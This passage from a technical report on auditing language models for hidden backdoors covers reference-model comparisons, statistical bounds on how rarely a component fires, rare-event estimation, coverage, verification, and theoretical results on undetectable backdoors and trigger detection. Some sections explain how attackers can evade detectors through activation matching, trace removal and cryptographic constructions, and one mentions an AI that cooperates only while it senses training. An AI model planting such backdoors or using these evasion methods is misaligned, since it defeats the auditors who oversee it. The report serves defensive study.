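Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, measured this problem with a control that the Harry Potter experiment lacked. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. For each one, they also trained an honest model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They then compared every model with the original and listed the words most closely associated with the differences.

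The experiments compared the suspect with a reference model in three ways, using the weights that write to the residual stream, the average change in activations on ordinary text, and the change in predictions. The activation comparison follows *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, the best weight comparison and the prediction comparison both ranked a whale word first. No method ranked whale words high for the honest control, so this result was specific to the backdoor.

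The controls showed that two other results were false detections. In one version of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, words about refusal ranked near the top, but they ranked just as high in the honest model. A separate method for finding triggers in the weights ranked several of them first or second, but it also ranked them high in the controls. The method had found words that the model learned to detect, whether or not they activated anything.

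These tests were also easier than many real audits, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the finetuning data. If a company finetunes a model on a million clean examples and an attacker adds a few hundred, most of the difference between the suspect and the reference model will come from the clean ones.

### An adversary who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an adversary who trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. This weakened the signal, but it also made the backdoor much less reliable. They tested only this backdoor and one type of evasion, so other attackers may do better.

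Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive training that removed its traces from ordinary text. After this training, comparing activations and predictions mostly failed, but comparing weights still worked. Other changes defeated the weight comparison but not the other two, so an auditor should compare both the weights and the model's behaviour. Removing the traces from ordinary text might work less well against activation-matched finetuning, which looks for disagreement on particular prompts rather than an average change, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

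### Comparing a single component

For an inactive component c, the auditor could compare its own output in the two models instead of the whole residual stream:

difference(c, x) = ‖output of c in the suspect on x − output of c in the reference on x‖

Prompts with a large difference would be good candidates for ablation tests. The comparison makes sense only if the component has a counterpart in the reference model, so the reference should be an earlier version of the suspect. A reference trained by activation matching is less suitable, even if it started from that version. It is trained to match the sum of all the components' outputs, and it can reach the same sum with different contributions from its heads and neurons. Adding each component's output to the training loss might prevent this.

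An auditor who has a trusted original can start by comparing the component's weights in the two models. If they are identical, the component responds to a given input the same way in both, although changes in earlier layers may alter its inputs. If they differ, the auditor can copy the original weights into the suspect and see which answers change. If someone has reordered the neurons without changing what the model does, the auditor must match them up before comparing or copying weights.

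Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that finetuning hardly changes the overall distribution of their attention-head scores, so a head that is inactive in the original model and active in the suspect would be worth investigating. But a head that behaves similarly in both models on ordinary text could still have a hidden conditional function. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, and found that some heads in the backdoored version focused on the trigger when it was present but had normal attention patterns on clean text.

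No published study appears to have used a reference model to decide whether a particular inactive component is idle. The weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues comes closest, because it examines each layer's attention and MLP output matrices separately. Each column of the MLP matrix is one neuron's output vector, so an auditor could extend the comparison to single neurons. But the researchers looked for the main directions of change in each whole matrix, and a change to one neuron could be too small to appear among them.

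## Calculating what a clean test result rules out

Some components will still show no effect after the auditor has swept many domains, searched for triggers and compared the model with a reference model. The auditor can then calculate how often these components might activate on inputs like those tested, but can't conclude that they are idle.

### The basic bound

Suppose a component activates on a random prompt from the audit distribution with probability p. "Activates" can mean that its effect exceeds the tolerance t or that its output exceeds a certain size, as long as the auditor checks the same thing on every prompt. If the prompts are independent, the probability that none of n prompts activates the component is

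(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the luckier the component must be to stay silent throughout. The auditor rules out every p for which this would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After a million clean prompts, the limit is about 3 in a million. A component within that limit could still activate 3,000 times in a billion prompts, and popular models handle billions. To show that a component is inactive as defined at the start of this report (its effect exceeds t on at most a share e of inputs), the auditor needs about 3/e clean prompts.

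The 95% confidence means that if p is above the limit, the procedure wrongly clears the component less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability would also depend on how likely a hidden function was before the tests.

The prompts must also be independent. If an auditor cuts 10,000 documents into a million passages, a component that responds to a document's subject will tend to activate on all of that document's passages or none of them. In the worst case, the million passages count as only 10,000 tests, and the limit is 3 in 10,000.

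### Many components at once

An auditor who tests all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts and lists the silent ones needs a stricter calculation. If every head had an activation probability exactly at the limit of 3/n, about 51 of them would stay silent by luck. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, the auditor divides the 5% among the heads:

p ≤ 1 − (0.05/1,024)^(1/n) ≈ 9.9/n

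This works even though all the heads receive the same prompts, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The limit rises slowly with the number of components:

| Components tested | Limit for each silent component | Activations still possible per billion uses, after a million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
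| 1,024 (heads in Llama-3.1-8B) | 9.9/n | 9,900 |
| 524,288 (neurons in Rnj-1) | 16.2/n | 16,200 |

The auditor can avoid the correction by choosing the list before testing it on new prompts. If no component on the list activates on any of n new prompts, the basic bound applies to the single event "at least one of them activates", so the probability of that event is at most 3/n. But if a component does activate, the auditor can't remove it and keep the 3/n limit for the rest, because that would again be choosing the list by its results.

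### Inputs that the tests don't represent

The limit on activation probability applies only to the audit distribution. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the audit, the activation probability in use is at most k times that limit. For example, if one audit prompt in 10,000 is Python code but half of a software company's prompts are, k is 5,000, and a limit of 3 in a million becomes 1.5%.

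Measured probabilities do vary this much. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models write extremely long answers to prompts made of semi-random tokens. One Nemotron model wrote at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of the prompts from one distribution, but on 0.93% of those from another.

For an attacker, k has no useful limit. A random string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 matches a particular trigger about 3 times in 10²³, so we would expect a backdoored model to pass a million such tests, which gives a limit of 3 in a million. That limit is correct, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can put the trigger in every prompt.

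To get around this, Wu and Hilton (2024) suggest in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the auditor could use a distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. They have in mind a model that behaves well until it detects that training is over. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model's output on a nonsense prompt couldn't meet the definition by accident. The auditor would then need to estimate probabilities far too small for the 3/n bound.

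### Rare-event estimation

Ordinary sampling takes many runs to measure the rate of even moderately rare events. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. Rare-event estimation methods are designed to need far fewer.

Wu and Hilton introduced the problem for language models. They asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next when each input token was drawn at random, for example from Python code or Spanish text. They used models with one, two and four layers and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To measure these probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs, too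 few for most of these events to occur even once.

#### Searching for the inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the difference. If P(x) is the original probability of input x and Q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, the estimate is

p ≈ average over inputs from Q of [ P(x)/Q(x), if x causes the event; otherwise 0 ]

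Suppose the event happens whenever a certain word appears, which is once in a million prompts. If the new distribution includes the word in half of the prompts, each success counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million. About half of the samples succeed, so the average is 1 in a million, which matches the original rate.

One of Wu and Hilton's two versions uses gradients to raise the probability of each helpful token separately, so it can miss events that depend on a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens in a row. The other version takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that bring the target token closer to being chosen.

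Both methods give an estimate of zero unless they find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a scrambled code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a particular hash, but easy to calculate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

Importance sampling works well when failures have something in common. Kim and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems with varied names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. After learning which values caused failures, their method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. With a secret trigger, the method has nothing to learn from unless some of the early samples activate it.

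#### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's other approach records the model's final internal vectors on ordinary samples and splits each one into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder and counts how many combinations would make the model choose the target token. It doesn't look for a real input that would do so.

Suppose, for example, that the event requires the two parts to add up to more than 10. Two samples have parts (6, 1) and (2, 5). Both add up to 7, so neither causes the event. Recombining them gives four pairs, one of which is 6 + 5 = 11, so the estimate is one in four. With 65,536 samples, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, and the method can count those that cause the event without checking each one.

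If both parts contribute equally to the event, the number of samples needed falls from about 1/p to 1/√p, or from 100 million to 10,000 for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. If only one part matters, recombination adds nothing. The estimate is also biased unless the parts are independent. Wu and Hilton choose a split that makes the parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. Using many more samples improved the method only up to a point, which suggests that dependence was the main remaining problem.

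They scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
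| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, because an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. A real auditor doesn't know the true probabilities, so they can't make this adjustment.

#### Climbing through levels

A newer approach divides one rare event into several more common ones. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers, which had at least 878 tokens. From these, they generated similar prompts whose answers also met that minimum, and again kept the longest 10%, which raised the minimum to 1,719 tokens and then, after another round, to 8,118. Of the last set of prompts, 33.5%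 reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary samples would have produced about one such answer, which is too few for a good estimate.

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied levels to internal vectors instead of prompts. For each vector, the score s is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model chooses the target when s reaches zero. With rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where L_K = 0, the probability is

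p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The method starts with 2,000 recorded vectors and sets the first level so that about 40% of them pass. It copies the ones that pass until there are 2,000 again, then moves each copy in small random steps. It rejects any step that takes a vector below the current level and favours vectors that are likely under a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activations. It then raises the level and repeats. At 40% per level, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

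#### The best estimator depends on the cost of errors

Parulekar and Liu compared their method with Wu and Hilton's on the same models, input distributions and range of probabilities. They used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they didn't need to adjust the estimates. They also fixed a bug in the recombination code. Their loss has a setting for how much worse it is to underestimate a probability than to overestimate it. These are the average losses for models with one, two and four layers:

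| Method | Both errors cost about the same | Underestimates cost much more |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Recombining activations | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Levels | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

(The two columns use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.)

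Importance sampling does worst here because it often finds no input for the rarest tokens and returns zero, a weakness that Wu and Hilton's adjustment had hidden. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, so it is the better choice when an underestimate would be harmful. The levels method is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution, which gives too little probability to extreme activations. The levels method also takes about 408 seconds per token in the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for recombination.

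An auditor looking for backdoors should worry more about underestimates than overestimates, and so should start with recombination. Because recombination tends to overestimate, a high estimate is a reason to search harder for a real input. Even the reference values are imprecise at this scale, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

### Estimating how often a component activates

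All of these experiments concern a model's output. To test an inactive component the same way, the auditor would first need a different score. For a ReLU neuron with input vector x, weights w and bias b, the natural score is w · x + b, because the neuron activates when this exceeds zero. The auditor would record x on ordinary text and fit a distribution to it, as Parulekar and Liu do at the end of the model.

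Recombination would also need a different splitting direction. Wu and Hilton split the vectors along the shortest direction that leads to the event. For a single neuron, this is the direction its weights respond to, so the remainder has no influence on the neuron and recombining the parts adds no information. Rescaling the data to have equal variation in all directions, then splitting along a direction at 45 degrees to this one, would divide the influence equally between the two parts. The estimate would then rely heavily on the parts being independent.

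An attention head is harder to analyze because its output depends on the vectors at every earlier position, so the auditor would have to model a whole sequence of vectors. To measure the head's effect on the model's output, and not just the size of the head's own output, the auditor would also have to run the rest of the model with and without the head for each score.

The larger problem for an auditor is that methods based on internal vectors extrapolate from ordinary text. A trigger may produce vectors unlike any in the recorded sample, as the trigger features in Gaperon suggest, and the fitted distribution could then give them almost no probability. The levels method may also err in the opposite direction by reaching vectors that no text produces. An estimate, whether low or high, therefore doesn't prove whether a component is idle or conditional.

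Searching over real prompts avoids this problem, but importance sampling requires the probability of each prompt. These probabilities were easy to compute in Wu and Hilton's tests because the distributions treated tokens as independent. For ordinary text, a separate language model would have to supply them. Like the token searches described earlier, a search by levels fails if only the exact trigger raises the neuron's score.

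Two other methods estimate how often a model that samples its answers at random will respond harmfully to a fixed prompt. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly copy promising unfinished answers and drop others, reweighting the answers to keep the estimate unbiased. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe. Both methods could help an auditor study a suspicious prompt, but neither searches for a prompt that activates a component.

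#### Calculating activations without samples

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, is also developing a way to calculate the distribution of activations directly from the weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. To be more accurate, they also track higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

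This method would suit an auditor because it gives estimates for the neurons in every layer, not just for the output. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But those networks were plain MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, whereas a language model has attention layers, trained weights and text as input. The accuracy guarantees also hold on average over random weights, so they don't cover a network where someone has deliberately set a few weights to create a backdoor.

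### Test coverage

Software engineers judge their tests in a related way, by recording which parts of a program the tests have run. Suppose a program contains a faulty line that runs only if a 32-bit input equals the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random inputs would match this value about once in 4.3 billion attempts, but a coverage report would immediately show that the line had never run, and a programmer could then read the code to find the condition.

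Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, use this example to explain why neural networks need their own measure. A network's code is mostly the same multiplications for every input, so a single random input often ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage:

coverage = (neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test) / (all neurons)

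The inactive neurons on an auditor's list are the ones the tests have not covered. DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate uncovered neurons and make several similar networks disagree. A disagreement means at least one of the networks is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs. Across 15 models with 132,057 neurons in total, DeepXplore found thousands of errors. In one, a self-driving system steered into a guardrail when the researchers darkened the image. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random inputs.

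Full coverage would not show that a network has no hidden function. A neuron that responds to the word "weather" counts as covered after one weather report, even if another input makes it do something harmful. Tests can also miss combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues describe an imaginary classifier that mistakes a face for a car only if its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. Testing it on ordinary faces and red cars would cover both neurons without revealing the error.

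Later measures are more detailed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another that counts neurons pushed outside the range seen in training. The second could help an auditor, because a trigger might push a neuron far beyond its usual values. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also includes a measure adapted from the testing of safety-critical software, which checks whether changing one neuron alone changes a neuron in the next layer.

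#### Whether coverage predicts errors

Only weak evidence supports the idea that high coverage means good testing. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) warns that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) reported tests on language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs containing harmless noise, which suggests that coverage rose because the inputs were new and that the errors had little to do with it. Using coverage to guide test creation increased the number of successful adversarial inputs by only a few percent.

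Coverage was better at measuring variety. It changed as expected when the range of inputs widened in 26 of 33 configurations, and when the categories were better balanced in 30. An auditor could use it to check whether a domain sweep is varied enough and to see which neurons still need testing, but shouldn't treat a high coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

### Unused circuits in hardware

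The closest precedent for treating inactivity as a warning sign comes from chip design. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip during design and that stays inactive until a rare signal arrives. The designers' ordinary tests are unlikely to include that signal, just as ordinary tests of a model are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

In 2010, Matthew Hicks and colleagues published a check called unused circuit identification, which compares pairs of points in a circuit during the designers' tests. If the values at two points always match, a plain wire could have replaced the logic between them without changing any test result, so the check flags that logic as a possible Trojan. Like ablation, it tests whether the output would have been the same without a part. It also has the same weakness, because a legitimate circuit for a rare emergency can look as unused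 as a Trojan.

FANCI, which Adam Waksman and colleagues published in 2013, analyses the circuit's logic without relying on the designers' tests. For each input to a piece of logic, it estimates how often changing that input would change the output, over all combinations of the other inputs. In a circuit that compares a 32-bit number with a secret value, changing one bit affects the output only if the other 31 bits already match, which happens in about one combination in 2.1 billion. FANCI flags inputs with such a small influence.

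An auditor could investigate the same question about a neuron by varying its inputs directly instead of waiting for a text that produces the right ones. Other researchers have since designed malicious circuits that neither check detects.

### Proving that a neuron stays off

Verification replaces samples with a proof about every input in a chosen region. If a proof shows that a neuron can't activate anywhere in the region, its activation probability there is zero, no matter who chooses the input.

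The simplest method calculates the highest and lowest value that each neuron could have, layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1 and feeds two ReLU neurons, whose outputs are

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

A third neuron activates if a + b − 1.5 is above zero. Each of a and b can be as high as 1, so the simple calculation gives a maximum of 0.5 and can't rule out activation. But a and b can never both be positive. If the auditor splits the region at zero, b is zero in one half and a is zero in the other. The maximum is now −0.5 in both halves, which proves that the third neuron never activates.

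Exact methods use this kind of splitting, or solvers that do something equivalent. Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can produce about a billion cases, although good solvers eliminate many of them early. For example, the exact proofs by Serra and colleagues covered image classifiers with up to 1,600 neurons.

Methods that calculate bounds without exploring every case can handle much larger networks if the region is small. In 2022, the organisers of an annual competition for verification tools added VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But typical problems in this field involve slight changes to one image, which leave most neurons firmly on or off. To prove that a neuron is idle, an auditor needs a region that includes every text the model can accept.

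The auditor could define such a region by drawing a box around the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and allowing any vector in the box at every position. A proof for the box would cover every text of that length. However, nearly all the vectors in the box correspond to no token, and the calculated ranges widen with each layer, so the proof will usually fail even if no real text activates the neuron. Attention widens the ranges further because it multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. The weight-based limits described earlier avoid this growth, but they work only for components with very small weights or very negative biases.

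The auditor can test every input in a narrow enough region. Suppose a company uses a model only with a fixed form that has one blank for a single token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, proving that a component has no effect on any version of the form takes 32,000 runs, or 32 seconds at 1,000 runs per second. With two blanks, it takes about 12 days, and with three, more than 1,000 years.

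## What can be guaranteed with full access to the weights

Testing every input is impossible for most models, and proofs about whole ranges of inputs usually fail for large ones. Theorists have proved that for some networks, no efficient analysis can determine whether the model contains a backdoor, even with all the weights. They have also proved that defenders can succeed at closely related tasks. Whether a defender can succeed depends on how the attacker planted the function, what the defender has to work with, and what the defender must decide.

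### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, always gets it approved, and sell this trick to applicants. The bank wouldn't discover the trick by measuring the model's accuracy on past applications.

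In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains the model and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size (polynomial time). Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability extends this to tests that use all the weights.

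#### Any classifier, if the tester can only query it

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can use digital signatures to give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Anyone without the secret key can't forge a signature, so they can't find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

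The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

An auditor who reads the weights may notice the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it. But the auditor still can't efficiently find an input that activates it, because that would amount to forging a signature. Improving the trigger searches described earlier wouldn't change this, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor produce new ones.

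#### Random networks, even if the tester has the weights

The white-box proofs cover a much narrower class of models, networks with a single hidden layer of random weights in which training adjusts only the output layer. In one version, each hidden neuron computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker chooses the hidden weights so that adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign.

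Suppose three hidden neurons output 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2, and the output weights are 1, 2 and 3. The total is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the model approves the loan. Adding the key flips the sign of all three outputs, the total becomes −0.4, and the model rejects it. The same key works on every input, so anyone who compares an original input with its triggered version can copy the backdoor.

The tampered weights look like ordinary random numbers except along one secret direction, where they cluster around evenly spaced values. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting this pattern is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. In a second version, for ReLU neurons, detection is at least as hard as finding a planted clique, a group of points in a large random network that someone has secretly connected to one another.

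The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise trains the model honestly. A bank could therefore demand proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself, or have several parties generate them jointly.

#### How far the white-box result extends

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these networks are unusual because their weights come from a known random distribution, which gives a tester a clear definition of a clean model. Testers have no such definition for an ordinary trained model.

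*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies a more serious weakness in the cosine version. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

Their own construction does give the owner such power, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z that the matrix maps to nearly zero. For any input x, the model then gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. In a demonstration, the researchers altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network's output stayed unusually close to that for the original.

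Even a tester with unlimited computing power and full access to the weights could hardly detect this backdoor. The distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is small if the layer compresses strongly. The backdoor is hard to detect because honest models of this kind also map some pairs of different inputs to nearly equal outputs. The trainer knows how to produce such pairs, which is infeasible for anyone else under standard assumptions about lattices.

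Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, since their first layer is trained. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of the white-box result to some language models, but it relies on obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. In that extension, even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs. The theorems therefore don't show that a backdoor in an ordinary language model is undetectable, but if their assumptions hold, they rule out an efficient detector that works for every neural network.

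### Judging one suspicious input

A defender who can't certify a model in advance may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class of functions.
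2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

The defender has the full description of one function and can draw more random inputs, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time. A defender who wins reliably can monitor prompts as they arrive, but hasn't shown that the model has no backdoors. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that detecting a backdoor without a particular input to check can be impossible.

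#### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, the defender's task could be impossible even with very simple functions. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an f that answers 1 on the trigger, then in effect remove this backdoor by choosing an f* that answers 1 on some other random string. The defender would then see a function that answers 0 on the given input, as an honest function does on almost every input.

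In the actual game, the attacker must choose f first, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. The backdoored function must then output 1 on the trigger, and the defender can win by rejecting any input that produces a 1.

This requirement limits how far the results apply to functions that arise by accident. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as a model for an AI system that learns to cooperate only while it detects signs of training. They warn that a defence that relies on a randomly drawn trigger may not carry over to such a system, because nobody draws its trigger at random.

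#### The best possible confidence

The answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. One measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one number either way, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Functions that output 1 only inside an interval have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two numbers in all four ways, but they can't label the outer two of three numbers 1 and the middle one 0.

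For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their full proof puts the best probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or at one half if these values are lower. With d = 1,000, this gives:

| Largest share of inputs on which f and f* disagree (ε) | Guaranteed probability of winning | No defender can guarantee more than |
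|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |

Rarer triggers make this defence easier, even though they make a backdoor harder to find by sampling. The defender uses the received function's answers on ordinary inputs to predict what the honest function would answer on the suspicious one. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the defender records the answers on 200,000 random inputs. The chance that any of these inputs falls where f and f* disagree is at most 20%, so the recorded answers usually all match the honest function's. When they do match, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with perhaps a few thousand fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's answer.

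The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses inputs that the function class can label in every possible way. Changing only the trigger's label then produces another function in the class that looks just as normal as the original, so the defender has no basis for choosing between them.

Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, d, but a secret trigger can also be extremely rare. If d were a trillion, the guarantee would still be 98.5% for a backdoor that affects one input in 10¹⁵. A particular five-token string is much rarer than that among random strings. The obstacle for large models is that the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

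#### Defenders with limited computing power

The defender can replace the slow prediction method with any efficient learning algorithm for the class. Such an algorithm takes random labelled examples and, in polynomial time, finds a rule that is probably close to correct. Christiano and colleagues proved that every class with such an algorithm has an efficient defence if ε is small enough.

In a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function, there is a class of functions that is trivial to defend against backdoors even though nobody can learn it efficiently. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function that stays close to the original.

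They also proved that no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits in general, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and polynomial-size circuits can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a given length. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from.

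The honest circuit in the proof is a scrambled version of a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker removes the information about the trigger from the key, stores a wrong answer for the trigger in the circuit, and scrambles the result. The wrong answer looks as random as the right one, and the scrambling hides that the circuit treats one input differently. Even with the whole circuit and the trigger, the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing whether the circuit has been altered.

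Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit. They think it more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in the informal sense that they are hard to understand. They also note that the original key would make the trigger easy to recognise, so records of how a model was trained might help a defender even when the weights alone do not.

#### A defence that reads the mechanism

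For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that requires no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, following branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender counts the different bits the tree checks on the suspicious input and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the defender wants to be right 99% of the time. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender rejects inputs that reach depth 17 or more, where each leaf receives fewer than one input in 100,000. Because there are at most 1,000 leaves, fewer than 1% of inputs get that deep in an honest tree.

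This test catches a backdoored tree with a probability of at least 99% if the tree disagrees with the original on fewer than one input in 10¹⁰. The two trees give different answers on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees, so fewer than one input in 10¹⁰ can do so. This requires the trigger's depths in the two trees to add up to at least 34. Because the trigger is random, its depth in the original tree is at most 16 with a probability of at least 99%. Its depth in the backdoored tree is then at least 18, and the defender rejects the tree.

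The defence takes about as long as running the tree once. It is the closest of these results to an audit of inactive components, because it flags inputs that use parts of the tree ordinary inputs almost never reach. But it depends on the simple structure of trees, and Christiano and colleagues don't have a similar defence for neural networks.

### Backdoors planted through training data

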